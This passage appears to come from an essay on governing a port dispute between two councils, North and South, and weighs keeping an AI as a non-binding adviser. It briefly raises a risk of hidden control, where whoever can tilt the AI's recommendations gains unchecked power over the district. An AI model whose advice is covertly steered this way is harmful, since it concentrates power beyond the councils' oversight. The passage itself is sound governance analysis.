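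Keeping the AI as an adviser avoids most of these problems. Neither council would need a key, because either could ignore the AI, and a withdrawal like the one in June would leave the district without a consultant rather than without a court. But the two sides would still have their original problem, since North could read an excellent opinion awarding the port to South and refuse to move. Hidden control would also remain a risk. If both councils routinely followed the AI's recommendations, anyone who could tilt those recommendations would have a great deal of power over the district, and the treaty would contain no procedure for taking it away.
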